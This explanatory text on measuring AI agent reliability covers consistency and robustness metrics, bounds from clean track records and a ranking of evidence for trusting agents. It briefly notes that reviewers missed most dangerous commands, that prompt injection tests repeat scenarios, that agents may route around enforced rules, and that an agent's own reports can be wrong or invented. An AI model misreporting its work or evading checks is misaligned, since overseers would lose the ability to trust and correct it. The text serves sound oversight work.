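A good experiment would use a constraint that covers one kind of error but not another. Suppose the HR assistant displays "software has matched this amount to the approved request". A user who understands the message can stop checking the amount but should keep checking the recipient. If users stop checking both, the message has made them more confident without helping them judge when to rely on the assistant.

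### Measuring an agent's reliability

Users can match their trust to an agent's dependability only if someone has measured that dependability, and a task success rate leaves out much of what they need to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it asks | How they measure it |
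| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times; compare the results, the steps and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword the request, change data formats or make tools fail, then compare success rates |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Compare its stated confidence with its actual results |
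| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a model judge each violation and its severity |

For consistency of results, let $s_t$ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$, and $T$ the number of tasks. The score works out as

$$1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} s_t(1-s_t).$$

Two agents can have the same 90% success rate but differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at a tenth scores 1 for consistency, while an agent that succeeds at each of the ten tasks 90% of the time scores 0.64. The first agent's user can learn which task not to give it.

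Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the requests reduces the success rate from 80% to 60%, robustness is 0.75.

Predictability has two parts, *calibration* and *discrimination*. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. For that, users need discrimination, which means the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

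The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of a violation. In 100 tasks, one severe violation (severity 1) and four mild ones (severity 0.25 each) both give a score of 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. As this example shows, the safety score can hide them too, so a buyer should ask to see the individual violations.

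One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible gains on GAIA.

Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Results still varied from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

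Agents' success rates rose substantially while their reliability improved only slightly. Both can be true because Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be separate from success rates. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and it doesn't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

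### How much a clean record proves

Users often trust an agent because it hasn't failed yet. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean record of 500 cases therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but 500 cases are too few to show it. The last column of this table assumes an HR assistant that pays 20 bonuses a month.

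| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 months |
| 0.6% | 500 | 25 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 years |

Safety-critical industries need much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate this way would take about three billion flight hours without such an error. For Nolla's acne pilot in Utah, a first stage of 100 patients with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

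One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. An agent with one failure in 500 cases has a bound of about 0.9%, and it would need roughly 290 more cases without a failure to bring the bound back to 0.6%.

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers detect only a share $d$ of failures, the bound becomes about $3/(nd)$. If reviewers catch half of all failures, 500 cases with no detected failures give a bound of 1.2%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the bound is about 4.4%.

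Repeating a test case adds less evidence than trying a new one. For example, the 720 prompt injection attempts that failed against each Claude model in auto mode would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate if they were independent, but they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the bound is closer to 4%.

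A change to the agent or its work generally resets the count, because the old cases came from a different process:

- **A new model** can fail where the old one succeeded, even if it is better on average. New instructions can have the same effect, since many models are sensitive to wording.
- **A new task** brings different kinds of cases. Five hundred correct bonuses say little about how well the assistant handles dismissals.
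- **A new attacker** looks for the cases most likely to fail. A record of ordinary requests can't limit the success rate of an attack designed to break the agent, and an attacker who finds one that works can use it repeatedly.

Users probably don't reset their trust completely when a model is upgraded, given that beliefs carried over in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. An organisation can quickly rebuild part of the model's track record by running the new version on a large set of automated tests. Limits enforced outside the model still apply after an upgrade. A finance system that rejects any bonus above $1,000 will do so whichever model proposes the payment.

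### Ranking the grounds for trust

A user can have several reasons to trust an agent, some stronger than others. This ranking starts with the evidence that depends least on the agent behaving well.

| Ground for trust | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Enforced guarantee | The agent can't take a certain action | The rule is wrong or incomplete, or the agent finds another route |
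| 2. Independent test | How often the agent fails on known cases | Real work differs from the test |
| 3. Monitored use | How often people find failures in real work | People miss failures, or conditions change |
| 4. System logs | What the software recorded | Records are missing, or nobody understands them |
| 5. The agent's own account | What the agent reports having done | The report is wrong, incomplete or invented |

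How to rank these grounds for trust is a matter of judgement. Monitored use can be better evidence than a test that doesn't resemble the real work, especially if someone checks the results. An enforced guarantee also covers the least. If software matches each bonus to an approved request, the manager can stop checking the amount, but still needs tests or monitoring to know how often the assistant chooses the wrong person named Sarah.

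Logs rank below monitored use because they only record events, and someone still has to judge whether the events were right. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out which claims different records can support. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that nobody has changed a record since the system computed the fingerprint, but not that the record was true. A digital signature can link an approval to a manager's key, but it cannot show that the manager understood what the agent would do.

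A log may also be incomplete. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as

$$C=\frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should have left a record and $M$ is the number that did. If the bank reports 200 bonus payments and the log contains approvals for 190 of them, coverage is 95% and someone should investigate the other ten. The 200 has to come from a source other than the log. Counting only the payments in the log would leave out the missing ones and make coverage look perfect.

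Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight models could find decisions that a user would want to verify. Some of the tests used real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as a clean-up that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. Organising the record into linked actions and evidence improved most scores, but even then no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures used for these sessions. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model reading the logs will notice the decisions that matter.

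The last source of evidence is the agent's own account of its work. Brömme considers such reports useful but insufficient, because the agent filing the report may also be the one under review. A claim of success therefore needs support from records the agent can't write, as in a good evidence gate. The agent's visible reasoning is part of its account, so it needs the same support.
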